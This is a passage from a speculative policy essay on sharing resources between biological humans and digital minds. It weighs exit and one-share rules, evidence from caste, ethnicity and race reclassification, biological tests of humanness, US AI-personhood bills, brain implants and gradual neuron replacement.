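The exit rule also limits how many people leave. Suppose every digital mind is an upload of one of today's eight billion people, and people care only about how much life their share can support. As people left, each remaining person's share would grow and each upload's share would shrink, until leaving no longer gave anyone more life. With a 10% reservation, about 7.4 million people would still be biological at that point. Under policy C, about 6,700 would be. The one-share rule sets no such limit, because uploading keeps its 120-to-1 advantage even for the last biological person.

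Real people care about much more than this. Also, most of the digital minds in Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios are not uploads. Digital minds designed from scratch could fill the digital side long before billions of humans had left, so the financial reason to leave under the exit rule would disappear sooner.

### Leaving early and leaving late

When there are few digital minds, each has an enormous share. Under policy C, someone who joined the first million would receive about 80 million times as much as a human. Her income would halve whenever the digital population doubled. If it doubled every year, her lifetime total would equal about 160 million years of human income, and she would receive half of it in the first year. She could save most of this income and live very comfortably long after the newcomers had become poor.

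Suppose instead that she left one year before the two shares became equal. She would receive two years' worth of human income in the first year, one in the second, half in the third and so on, for a total of four years' worth. At digital prices this would pay for 480 years of life at a human standard. If she waited another 11 years, her total would pay for about 12 weeks. These totals are too low because the doubling would have to stop eventually, but the difference between them shows why people might rush to upload.

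They would be rushing when the technology was least reliable. A healthy 30-year-old offered a 10% chance of surviving the scan should refuse, even if success would make her extremely rich, because the first few comfortable decades are worth far more to her than the next million. But some people would misjudge the risk, and companies selling scans would have an incentive to understate it. A society could avoid the rush by paying each newcomer a fixed amount regardless of when she arrived, but it would have to reserve most of the digital allocation at first for minds that didn't exist yet.

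A large early share might also be worth little to uploads unless someone could protect it. Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that, without a well-aligned AI to enforce the law, uploading would probably go well only for whoever uploaded early and then won the race to improve themselves. On this view, someone who had raised her IQ to 1,000 would still be at the mercy of a tyrant who had raised his to 10,000.

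A dying person's human share is about to end anyway, so her only financial question is whether a digital share would support a life worth living. It could do so long after the digital population had passed 9.6 quadrillion. An exit rule would therefore deter healthy people from uploading far more than it deterred the dying, and many people would plan to collect the human share for as long as their bodies lasted and then upload. In a common pool, everyone else would be about as well off as if uploading didn't exist, because each person's claim to a human share would end roughly when they would have died.

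But waiting is riskier for some people than for others. A man with early Alzheimer's disease would need a scan while his memories were intact, perhaps ten years before the disease killed him, and under an exit rule he would lose his human income for those years. A woman who planned to upload at 85 might die in a road accident at 60. Under the one-share rule, both could upload whenever the medical risk was lowest.

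People who left late might also struggle to support themselves by working. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition among digital minds could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which might be too little for humans or obsolete digital minds to live on. They also expect economic pressure to erase obsolete minds and give their hardware to newer, more productive ones. The upload of a retired teacher, thinking at human speed, would be obsolete from the first day. If she had uploaded to avoid dying in the hospital, she might still be erased when she couldn't pay for her server, unless she had a secure share of resources.

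### How people respond when a category carries resources

No society has yet offered people money to stay human, but several have made land, education or family rights depend on caste, ethnicity or race. Economists have measured how many people changed category as a result.

*Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation* (Cassan, 2013) studies a law that Britain introduced in colonial Punjab in 1901. Officials feared that indebted landowners would lose their land to moneylenders and revolt, so they drew up a list of "agricultural" castes and allowed members to sell or mortgage land only to other members. This nearly shut everyone else out of the land market. From 1902 the government also used the list to decide who could receive newly irrigated land along its canals, which made membership even more valuable.

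Cassan followed 86 groups of castes through the censuses of 1881 to 1921. Before the law, the agricultural castes had grown more slowly than the others. Afterwards, their growth relative to the others rose by about eight percentage points per decade. Epidemics killed millions in those years and might have affected some castes more than others, so Cassan also looked at the neighbouring Princely States, which had the same castes and probably the same diseases but were not under British law. The reversal did not occur there. Migration could not explain the reversal either, even if every later immigrant had belonged to an agricultural caste and no emigrant had.

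Cassan estimates that 656,177 people had switched by 1921. They were 7.5% of those who had a reason to, and they obtained between 3.9% and 8.2% of the land the government distributed. The switching was stronger in districts where agricultural status brought extra benefits. This is good evidence that large numbers of people will cross a boundary for resources, though it took them 20 years and most of those with a reason to switch did not.

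The 7.5% doesn't predict how many people would upload for money. A Punjabi who switched caste had to persuade neighbours and officials, but his body and mind stayed the same and he could in principle switch back, whereas a person can't reverse an upload that destroyed their brain. This suggests that fewer people would upload than would change a record for the same gain. But a new caste didn't offer a longer life or a faster mind, so the total number of uploads could be far higher.

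In China, the choice of ethnicity is close to permanent. Parents register each child under a single ethnicity, which must match at least one parent's. By custom, a child took the father's. The article *Official classification, affirmative action and self-identification* notes that this category appears on the person's identity card and "can hardly be changed". Minorities received benefits that varied by province, including permission to have more children and extra points in university entrance exams.

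Jia and Persson (2019), in *Individual vs. Social Motives in Identity Choice*, used censuses from 1982 to 2005 to study couples with a father from the Han majority and a mother from a minority. These couples could get the benefits of minority status for their child only by breaking with custom. After the one-child policy made that status more valuable, the share of their children registered as minorities rose by 7.8 percentage points, or 19% of its earlier level. Where the father belonged to the minority, custom and self-interest both favored minority status, and the parents' choices hardly changed.

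The policy's effect depended heavily on local custom. Jia and Persson divided the country's roughly 300 prefectures by how many of these couples had already given their children the mother's ethnicity in the early 1970s. The policy raised the minority share by 10.3 points where fewer than half had done so, and by 3.1 points elsewhere. They explain this with a model in which parents care about their reputation as well as the benefits. Where few families break with custom, those who do face a stigma. This stigma weakens as more families join them, which adds to the policy's effect.

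Similarly, a modest payment might persuade few people to upload while uploading still seemed shameful or strange, and then many once their friends had done it. Early surveys of how many people would upload could therefore be badly wrong. But the Chinese parents were making a permanent choice about a document, on behalf of a newborn who had no earlier identity to lose. Their choice was more like a parent deciding how to register a digital child than an adult deciding whether to upload.

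In both countries, the census records which category people ended up in but not what they believed about themselves. *Using Brazil's Racial Continuum to Examine the Short-Term Effects of Affirmative Action* (Francis and Tannuri-Pianto, 2012) comes closer to separating the two. The University of Brasília introduced racial quotas in 2004, and the researchers compared the race that applicants and students reported with ratings of their skin tone from photographs. They concluded that the quotas led some people to misrepresent their race, while others, especially those with the darkest skin, came to consider themselves black.

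In *Endogenous Race in Brazil* (2013), the same economists found that after the quotas began, students in the two darkest fifths by skin tone were less likely to call themselves white, and those in the darkest fifth were more likely to call themselves black. These changes brought their answers closer to how they looked, so it would be unfair to call all of this fraud. An upload who had thought of herself as posthuman might likewise sincerely start to think of herself as human once being human entitled her to a pension.

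Quotas may not be the main reason Brazilians have changed how they classify their race. *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil* (Freeman, Telles and Goldberg, 2024) reports that brown and black people recently became a majority there for the first time since the 19th century, mostly because people reclassified themselves. *Back to Black* (De Micheli, 2024) argues that affirmative action doesn't adequately explain the trend. *Raça e cor no Brasil contemporâneo, oportunismo político e tendência histórica*, an analysis of Brazil's censuses, gives more weight to how the nation defines itself in each period. Resources are only one reason people change categories, and if a culture came to admire uploads, everyone covered by the human reservation could choose to upload even if uploading brought them no extra resources.

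### Digital minds that want to count as human

The studies of caste, ethnicity and race are weak evidence about who would enter a scanner, but stronger evidence about who would falsely claim to be human, because a false claim changes only a record. Such claims would become attractive once the number of digital minds passed the point at which shares are equal. Under policy C, if there were 800 trillion digital minds, anyone who could move from the digital register to the human one would become ten times richer.

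A digital mind could also actually become human, for instance if engineers could write it into a newly grown brain and body. But it would then have to pay human prices, so it would gain only once there were more than 9.6 quadrillion digital minds. A digital mind that managed to count as human while staying on its server would gain much sooner, from 80 trillion onwards. The most obvious way to do this would be to pose as the upload of somebody who had died, with plausible memories to match.

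Even a small rate of success would be a serious problem, because digital minds would far outnumber humans. In Punjab, the two groups of castes were about the same size, so when 7.5% of one group switched, the other grew by roughly the same proportion. If eight billion humans shared a common pool and 7.5% of 80 trillion digital minds joined it, there would be six trillion new claimants, or 750 for every human, and each share would fall by more than 99%. Even if only one digital mind in 10,000 succeeded, every human's income would halve. With fixed shares, humans would lose nothing, and the false claims would reduce only what other digital minds receive.

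Officials would have to judge who was telling the truth, and people classify each other less consistently than it may seem. Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer (2026), in *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, examined records of 330,000 Brazilian workers who had also stood for political office. In over 20% of cases, the race an employer recorded differed from the one the worker declared, and employers often disagreed with each other about the same person. Among people with the same skin tone, those with a university degree were 10 percentage points more likely to be recorded as white than those who hadn't finished secondary school. A panel deciding which uploads were human might similarly favour the articulate and successful, which a digital mind could easily be.

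People in Punjab also found ways around the law that didn't require anyone to switch caste. Some castes lobbied the government to add them to the list, and the list grew over time. Moneylenders sometimes paid a member of an agricultural caste to take land in his own name for them. Digital minds could try both methods. They could campaign for a broader definition of "human", which would be hard to resist if they made up most of the electorate. Or they could pay a human to claim his share and pass most of it on to them, which even a perfect test of who was human would not prevent. He might agree readily if he already had more than he could use.

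## Defining humans by biology

Officials deciding which claimants are human could start by checking whether each one has a human genome, can have children with other humans, or has a living human body or brain. These traits usually go together, so lawmakers and judges have rarely had to decide which of them makes someone human. They would have to decide if the claimant were an upload, a heavily gene-edited person or an AI in a human body.

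### Three unusual claimants

Ruth, from the earlier example, has uploaded, and her brain did not survive the scan. Omar grew from an embryo in which geneticists had rewritten 10,000 letters of DNA, and he is healthier, stronger and cleverer than anyone before him. Iris is an AI that engineers designed from scratch. They used donated cells to grow a human body without a brain, then put the computer that runs Iris inside its skull.

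| What officials check | Ruth (upload) | Omar (gene-edited) | Iris (AI in a grown body) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Able to have children with ordinary humans | Fails | Depends on the edits | Passes if the body is fertile |
| Living human body | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Living human brain | Fails | Passes | Fails |

A genome test needs a standard human genome to compare against, and none exists. Robert and Baylis (2003), in *Crossing Species Boundaries*, note that people share about 99.9% of their DNA with each other, but not always the same 99.9%, so nobody has identified a sequence common to every human. The test could instead require a minimum similarity to other people. The legal scholar Daniel Gervais (2023), in *Not Quite Like Us?*, notes that this minimum would have to be well above 95%, because some other species share at least that much of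 our DNA. Chimpanzees differ from us by only 1.2% to 1.6%.

Omar would pass easily. Two unrelated people differ at about three million of the human genome's about three billion letters, and Omar has 10,000 edits, a three-hundredth as many. But the count doesn't measure what the edits do. Iris would pass too, because every cell in its body carries an ordinary donor's DNA.

The second test comes from a classic definition of species, which separates two populations if they do not successfully interbreed. The definition was meant for populations and works badly on individuals. Ruth couldn't have had children at 80 even before her scan. If Omar's designers had rearranged his chromosomes, he might be unable to have healthy children with an unedited woman, even if the rearrangement had no other effect. Robert and Baylis add that people who need medical help to reproduce are plainly still human.

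Requiring a living human body would include Iris but exclude a crash victim whose brain doctors kept alive in a machine. Gervais accepts a similar result. He argues that a person whose brain was moved to an artificial vessel would be the same individual but no longer human, because human thinking depends on signals from the body. This is hard to believe, since people paralysed from the neck down have lost many of those signals and are still clearly human.

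A brain test gives better answers in both cases, although for merged humans it would also need a minimum amount of living tissue. It would exclude Iris only while Iris ran on a computer. If the engineers also grew a brain and arranged its neurons to hold Iris's memories and character, Iris would pass the brain test too and would no longer be a digital mind. Gervais suggests that courts ask whether an entity is "a biological embodiment with the ability to be rational and moral", and this version of Iris might well qualify. A court also could not exclude Iris by demanding more ability, since Gervais counts newborn babies and people whose brain damage prevents them from using language.

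### Species without an essence

Biology doesn't settle these cases, because biologists have too many definitions of *Homo sapiens*. Robert and Baylis report that the literature contains between nine and 22 definitions of "species", and that biologists choose among them according to what they are studying.

The philosopher David Hull gave a reason to doubt that any list of traits could define humans. In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), he argued that species are "spatiotemporally localized individuals, historical entities", rather than classes like gold. Chemists can define gold by its atomic number, so anything with 79 protons in each nucleus is gold, wherever and whenever it exists. A species starts at a particular time and place, changes, and eventually ends. Its members belong to it because of how they are connected, like the branches of a tree, and not because they look alike. On his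 view, an animal on another planet that matched a dodo atom for atom would not be a dodo.

Hull applied the idea to people in *On Human Nature* (1986). Evolution depends on variation, so even if some trait were found in every human and in no other animal, this would be a temporary accident. Robert and Baylis observe that some people are born with no capacity for language, a popular candidate for such a trait, and nobody concludes that they belong to another species. Hull also said he could not see why people had to be essentially the same to have rights.

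On Hull's account, Omar is human, however unusual he is, because his parents were human. Iris has no parents, although the cells in its body descend from a donor's. Ruth's upload came from a member of the species, but not through biological reproduction. These answers depend on the claimant's descent, not on the claimant's body.

Other philosophers think traits can still help define a species. Robert and Baylis describe a view on which each species has a cluster of traits that tend to occur together for causal reasons, and a member needs enough of them but no particular one. Ruth's upload would have human memories, language and humour but no human anatomy or DNA, so whether she counted as human would depend on which traits were in the cluster and how many she needed.

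In *Plea for human nature*, Machery replies to Hull that an important notion of human nature is compatible with evolutionary biology. In *Human Nature*, Ramsey defends a "trait cluster" account that also avoids essences. Both may be right about what humans are like, but an official would still need a way to decide who is human.

A legal boundary can be useful without matching anything in nature. A voting age of 18 works because nearly everyone has a recorded date of birth, even though the brain doesn't change abruptly on an 18th birthday. The boundary between humans and animals has been even easier to apply, because every species more closely related to us than chimpanzees and bonobos is extinct. Robert and Baylis accept that fixed species exist "as moral constructs", since people rely on them when they decide what to eat or what to patent.

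But a boundary can be easy to use and still be unjust. Robert and Baylis compare species to race, which people also treat as fixed without biological support, and recall that Americans used to classify a person with one-eighth black ancestry as black. That rule was useful to the people who made it. A defender of the biological test has to show that it serves the purpose of the human reservation, not just that officials could apply it.

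Robert and Baylis also suggest an argument against creating part-human animals at all, which is that nobody would know what we owed them, a problem they call "inexorable moral confusion". A society could avoid similar confusion by banning both uploads and human bodies for AIs. The ban would be reasonable in Iris's case if the engineers hadn't built Iris yet, but it would let people like Ruth die to keep the definition of a human clear.

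### What the law says now

US federal law contains only a partial definition of "human being". The *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002* provides that "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" include "every infant member of the species homo sapiens who is born alive". To be born alive, the infant must leave the mother's body completely and then show a sign of life, such as breathing or a heartbeat.

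Because the Act uses the word "include", its definition sets a minimum and excludes nobody. The Act covered Omar from birth. It doesn't cover or exclude Ruth's upload, which is not an infant and never left a mother's body. Iris's body grew in a tank, so the Act doesn't cover it either, but it also wouldn't cover an ordinary baby from an artificial womb. A court would almost certainly call that baby human anyway, because judges also rely on the ordinary meaning of words.

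In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law. According to Gervais, the court relied on a Supreme Court precedent that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. Ruth's case would depend on whether judges thought the ordinary meaning of "human being" could include a program, and most judges today would probably say no.

Since 2011, US patent law has also barred claims that cover a "human organism", but it does not define the phrase. This might prevent a company from patenting Iris's body, but an upload is not an organism in the usual sense. Gervais finds such precedents of little use for distinguishing humans from machines, because courts developed them to distinguish humans from animals, and the definitions in abortion law mainly concern when a human life begins.

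State legislators have been more direct about AI. Since 2022, lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills that declare AI non-conscious, deny it legal personhood or take related steps, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws enacted in Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

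In April, Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) describes as excluding AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists it as one of four such bills that have passed, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a similar bill, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

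Legal personhood differs from being human. Gervais points out that the law can make almost anything a person, including a river or a company. But personhood generally decides who can own things, so these laws could matter a great deal in a resource split. Ohio's bill calls AI systems "nonsentient," according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* reports that the bill would also stop them from having legal rights as property owners. A digital mind that could own nothing couldn't directly hold a share of either the human reservation or the digital allocation.

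The term "AI" may not cover an upload. One definition in federal law describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Ruth runs on a machine and makes decisions, but nobody defined her objectives for her, so her lawyer could argue that she is not an AI. Utah's law would be harder to get around because it also denies personhood to inanimate objects, and a court might decide that a server is one.

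The wording of these laws might cover Ruth, but the lawmakers' reasons apply to her less well. Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wanted to stop companies from blaming their products for accidents. Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* gives the example of a self-driving car. Ruth is not a company's product, and if she had legal standing, people could sue her for what she did. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* identifies religious belief and child safety as other common motives, and argues that it is too early for lawmakers to make a lasting decision about personhood. Legislatures can repeal these laws, but uploads who weren't legal persons couldn't vote for legislators who would do so.

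*Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. If Ruth had frozen an embryo at 35, it might count as a person in those states, while the upload who remembered freezing it would not.

### Enhanced humans and the missing upper limit

Clinics and gene editors are still a long way from producing anyone like Omar. Parents who use IVF can already pay companies to rank embryos by genetic scores, including scores for predicted intelligence, but the likely gains are modest. Suppose a score explains 10% of the variation in IQ. Siblings' scores differ less than those of unrelated people, so choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by only about five points. Repeating that gain for ten generations could add 50 points, if the score remained accurate for people that unusual.

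Editing could in principle go further in a single generation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. He had targeted a single gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Copying Omar would therefore require far more edits and much better knowledge of what each one does.

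A biological test would keep people like Omar inside the human reservation however much they changed, because none of the four measurements has an upper limit on ability. Gervais thinks it is "not a close case" that someone with a brain chip who could recite the first 500,000 digits of pi would still be human, and says that physical enhancement alone would not disqualify anyone. Omar's great-grandchildren would still receive a human share even if they lived for a thousand years and understood physics that no ordinary person could follow, while Ruth, who thinks exactly as she did in the hospital, would get nothing.

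This result makes sense if the reservation exists to meet expensive needs, because Omar's family still needs food and housing. It makes much less sense if the reservation is meant to protect ordinary people from more powerful beings, because enhanced people could come to dominate the territory.

Moravec's "broad human bounds" attempt to prevent this by adding a limit on ability to the biological test. A person with a living brain and an ordinary genome could still lose human status by becoming too strong, too intelligent or too long-lived. Moravec gives no figures for these limits, and suitable ones would be hard to find.

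The longest human life on record is 122 years. If that were the limit, a healthy woman would have to leave Earth when she turned 123, even though her age made her no more dangerous. Intelligence matters more for safety but is harder to measure. IQ scores rank people against each other, and a score of 195 already corresponds to about one person in eight billion, so existing tests couldn't reliably measure anyone far beyond the present range. A clever person could also hide their intelligence by getting questions wrong on purpose.

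The limit might also rise over time. If it were set 10% above the best that any human had achieved, and each generation reached it, it would double in about seven generations. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to tie it permanently to the human range on a particular date.

A limit on ability would be especially unfair to children. Moravec's rule assumes an adult who chooses to exceed the bounds, but Omar's parents made that choice before he was born. Fining the parents or the clinic would be fairer than exiling the child. If his abilities later threatened other people, society could restrict those abilities without limiting his health or lifespan.

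### Checking, cheating and fairness

A biological test would be easy to give to almost everyone alive today. A cheek swab and a head scan are quick, and a mind on a server could undergo neither. This would be much simpler than deciding whether an upload's memories really belonged to a dead woman. The scan would also reveal the computer in Iris's skull. But if the engineers gave Iris a living brain, the scan might show nothing unusual, and officials would need records of where the body came from.

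The test would also be fairly hard to cheat. A digital mind would profit from posing as human mostly by collecting a human's share while keeping the low living costs of a digital mind, and it would lose that advantage if it had to live in a body.

A badly written test would leave easier ways to cheat. Gervais notes that engineers sometimes build neural networks with biological tissue. If any amount of living human brain tissue were enough, an AI could connect a dish of neurons to its server and claim a pension. If a living body were enough, a company could keep brainless bodies on life support and collect a share for each. To prevent both, the law would have to require a living brain that controlled the claimant's behaviour. Checking that would take a long examination, which would make the test less simple.

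The test does worst on fairness. An upload that functions and feels as Ruth did has her moral status under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, yet a biological test would take away her whole share because of what she is made of. The best defence is that biology is a rough measure of need, but that would justify only paying Ruth less, not paying her nothing if she still had bills to pay.

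Ruth could recover her share if engineers wrote her mind into a newly grown brain and body, and Iris could gain a share the same way. Both would then have ordinary DNA, a beating heart and a living brain, although only Ruth was promised anything when the split was made. Officials couldn't tell them apart by examining their bodies and would have to ask about their pasts.

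## People who are partly machine

A test for a living human brain also has to cover people who have only part of one. Samir, as we can call the stroke patient described at the start, began with an implant that formed new memories and ended with half his reasoning in silicon. Under an exit rule, officials would at some stage have to tell him that he had left the human group, and justify choosing that stage over the one before. A one-share rule avoids this problem because Samir keeps a single human share as long as any of his neurons remain.

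### Brain implants in 2026

Today's brain implants are much less advanced than Samir's. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by late November, when US regulators allowed it to start a late-stage trial. Its device records brain activity through flexible threads, and software turns a paralysed person's intended movements into computer commands. The device doesn't restore movement, sensation or natural speech. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists a trial that tries to decode words from the thoughts of people with severe speech impairments, and a planned one for people with severe vision loss.

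China is further ahead in bringing implants into ordinary medicine. Its regulator cleared the first invasive brain-computer interface for clinical use in March (Chu, *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, 2026). The device controls an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal injuries grasp things. Doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it by mid-November, according to the Chinese trade report *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (科技区角, 2026). Including trial participants, about 120 patients in China have lived with an implant for more than a month (Yicai Global, *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*, 2026).

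These devices carry signals out of a brain that still does all the remembering, reasoning and deciding, whereas Samir's first implant would have to take over a mental function. The closest thing to it may be an artificial hippocampus that a University of Southern California laboratory was developing to help people with severe memory loss form new memories (Turner and Schneider, 2020, *Could You Merge With AI?*). Even that would leave nearly all of a patient's 86 billion neurons in place, so no plausible rule would move today's patients out of the human group.

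### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Samir could become fully artificial without entering a scanner. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes a tiny device that attaches to one neuron, learns to imitate it, and then replaces it. More devices do the same for other neurons until no living ones are left. At 1,000 neurons per second, this would take about 1,000 days, according to an estimate Weber cites in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*.

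Suppose each device copies its neuron so well that Samir's behaviour never changes. After about 500 days he has 43 billion living neurons left and is half machine. If the legal limit is 50%, he is still human at that moment, but replacing the next neuron a thousandth of a second later takes him out of the human group. His memories, abilities and needs are the same before and after. Moving the limit to 10% or 90% would not help, because replacing a single neuron makes no noticeable difference there either.

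Chalmers uses a slower version to argue that the person survives. If doctors replace 1% of a man's brain, he is surely still the same man, and the same seems true of the next 1%. After 100 steps, the wholly artificial being must still be him. Anyone who disagrees has to say which step ended his life. That step can then be divided into smaller ones, until his death depends on the replacement of a single neuron.

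According to the blog post *Downloading Hauskeller*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller thinks it conceivable that replacing certain neurons would suddenly end the person. Some parts of the brain do matter far more than others, and a small injury to the brainstem can permanently end consciousness. But an injury stops neurons from working, while these replacements do the same work as the originals, so it is hard to see why replacing any of them would be fatal.

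Another answer is that survival comes in degrees, and Samir gradually dies over the 1,000 days. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, partly because our brains replace their matter all the time and we don't think this gradually kills us. He is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

Chalmers makes a similar argument about consciousness. It could vanish at one step, fade over many, or stay throughout. A sudden loss would again depend on one tiny part. If consciousness faded, there would be people who had lost most of their experience and sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. He therefore thinks consciousness would probably stay. But the argument assumes that the replacement parts are near-perfect copies, and many people would want parts that worked better than the originals.

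Susan Schneider, also a philosopher, is more doubtful. She warns in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) that anyone who enhances themselves may end their own life without knowing it. Turner and Schneider imagine a product called "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Merge kills the customer if people are essentially their living brains, but the customer may survive if people are essentially their memories and character. Asking the resulting mind wouldn't settle the question, because it would remember being the customer either way. Turner and Schneider provisionally advise people to avoid implants that replace brain tissue and to choose biological enhancements instead.

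Schneider thinks consciousness will be easier to test. Surgeons could replace tissue that supports some kind of experience with a chip and see whether the patient reports losing that experience. This test would detect chips that work badly. But a patient whose chip copied the tissue's output perfectly would give the same report whether or not the experience was gone.

Weber defends a position between these two, that people can survive gradual replacement but not being scanned and copied. A tree survives when its cells are replaced over many years, but swapping them all at once would produce a new tree. Weber's explanation is that in slow replacement the earlier tree is the main cause of how the later tree is, while in a sudden swap the main cause is something outside the tree.

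If Weber is right, Samir has a better claim to his human share than Ruth, whose brain did not survive her scan, even if both end up as the same kind of program on the same kind of server. Officials would need to know how each of them became a program. They would also need to set a minimum replacement time, which would be another arbitrary cutoff.

None of these philosophers has shown that Samir dies, so an exit rule would take a share away from someone who has quite possibly been alive the whole time. The rule might also become unpopular. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who are partly artificial and behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these people are conscious.

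### One share or part of two

A society that still wanted to sort merged humans could use a threshold rule, which assigns the whole person to one side. It could instead use a proportional rule, which lets the person draw on both the human reservation and the digital allocation. Let b be the biological fraction of the person, h a human's personal share and d a digital mind's. With a threshold of 50%, the person receives h if b is at least 0.5 and d otherwise. Under the proportional rule, the person receives

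bh + (1 − b)d.

If there are 800 trillion digital minds under policy C, a digital share is a tenth of a human share, h. Under the threshold rule, someone who is 51% biological receives h and someone who is 49% biological receives 0.1h. Under the proportional rule, they receive 0.56h and 0.54h.

The proportional rule seems fairer, and it fits the view that survival comes in degrees. If only 40% of the man who was promised a share is left, perhaps society owes him only 40% of it. But the rule fits the other purposes of a human reservation less well. If Samir has survived, society owes him everything it promised. If the reservation exists to meet expensive needs, his body needs as much food and housing as it did before his implants. Some benefits, such as living in Nairobi, also can't be divided the way a vote could be.

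### How much of Samir is machine?

Both rules need a value for b, which depends heavily on what officials measure. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If Samir keeps his whole brain but connects it to a 20-kilowatt processor, then measured by power he is 20/20,020 biological, or about 0.1%.

| Measure | Biological part |
|---|---|
| Power | 0.1% |
| Weight (1.4 kg brain, 280 kg processor) | 0.5% |
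| Original neurons still working | 100% |
| Decisions, if the processor only answers his questions | 100% |
| Legal identity | 100% |

Power is easy to measure but has little to do with being human. If engineers built a processor that did the same work on 2 kilowatts, Samir would go from 0.1% to 1% biological by this measure, without any change in how he thought.

Officials would also have to decide which machines are part of a person. A meteorologist who rents a 20-kilowatt computer to forecast storms is not a merged human. Turner and Schneider discuss a harder case, an Alzheimer's patient who relies on an external device to remember things. Whether the device is part of her mind or just a tool depends on which theory of the mind is correct.

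Most people care more about which part makes the decisions than which part uses the electricity. Officials could switch off the processor for a day and see which of Samir's choices changed. If he made the same choices more slowly, his brain was making the decisions. But if neither part could have reached a decision alone, there may be no correct percentage to assign to each, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

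Counting neurons would also become less reliable if people could buy more of them. Neuralink received a patent in November for an interface made of neurons grown outside the body, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Surgeons would lay these neurons on the brain's surface to grow into it, and a machine would communicate with them partly by light. Because the interface would add living cells, a patient connected to a computer this way would count as more biological than before.

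Legal identity is the simplest measure, since Samir has the same birth certificate throughout. But it would keep every merged human on the human side forever, so it amounts to a one-share rule. A line based on public opinion would move as opinion changed. *Human Enhancement Technologies and Our Merger with Machines* (Barfield and Blodgett-Ford, 2021) notes in its introduction that people a century ago might have thought today's enhanced people were beyond humanity.

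### Stopping just short of the line

A threshold gives people a reason to stop replacing brain tissue just before they reach it. Suppose Samir is 53% biological, and his doctors want to replace damaged tissue that makes up 4% of his brain and causes seizures. The operation would leave him 49% biological and cost him 90% of his income, so he might decide to live with the seizures. Under the proportional rule, he would lose about 6%.

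Tax records show how people respond to such lines. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studied about a million Pakistani tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. In Pakistan, crossing an income threshold raised the tax rate on all of a person's income, rather than only on the part above the threshold, as in most countries. At 300,000 rupees, for example, the rate for self-employed people rose by 2.5 percentage points, so earning one rupee over the threshold added about 7,500 rupees to a person's tax.

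Far more people than expected reported incomes just below each threshold, and fewer than expected reported incomes just above it. When a 2008 reform removed the jumps for wage earners, the clusters at the old thresholds disappeared, except for a small one at a threshold that also determined who had to file a return. This is strong evidence that the jumps caused the clusters.

Many people didn't respond, however. People in a range just above each threshold could have worked less and kept more money. Between 50% and 80% of the self-employed people in this range stayed there, and so did about 90% of the wage earners. Kleven and Waseem estimate that if nothing had held people back, the clusters would have been two to five times larger for the self-employed and ten times larger for wage earners. People who had filed returns in earlier years were less likely to stay in this range, which suggests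 that many of the others hadn't understood the rules.

Another Pakistani threshold is a closer match for a merged human, because it depended on the mix of a person's income rather than the amount. Anyone who got at least 50% of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it. For people with both wages and self-employment income, the difference in rates averaged more than six percentage points. Kleven and Waseem found a cluster of people just below 50% and a sharp drop in numbers above it. A surprising number of people reported exactly 50%, so they paid the higher rates. They may have been rounding, or tried to use the rule and misread it.

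Samir would probably respond more than these taxpayers did. He stands to lose 90% of his income rather than a few per cent, and few people would have brain surgery without asking what it would cost them. The main reason to expect a weaker response is that he might be very rich. In the simple model used earlier, losing 90% of his resources would take away only one of his 36 units of good, and he might gladly accept that to be free of seizures.

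Much also depends on how easily people can change what officials measure. Self-employed Pakistanis reported their own incomes, and tax enforcement was weak. Employers reported wages to the government, which made wages harder to fake. The clusters in wages were about two-thirds as large as those in wage earners' total taxable income. Similarly, people could adjust their power use in seconds, but changing the number of living neurons in their heads would require surgery.

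### Adding machine parts for money

People have the opposite incentive while digital minds are still scarce. With eight trillion digital minds under policy C, a digital share is ten times a human one. If the law measured power use and set the threshold at 50%, Samir could claim a digital share by connecting his brain to a processor that used 21 watts, about as much as a small laptop. He could disconnect it once digital minds became poorer than humans.

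Under the proportional rule, the 21-watt processor would raise his income to about 5.6 human shares, and a 20-kilowatt one would raise it to almost ten. His claim would be just as large if the processor only multiplied random numbers. The law would at least have to make the two fractions add up to one, as the formula does. If the law instead counted every new processor as an additional digital mind, he could enlarge his claim without limit.

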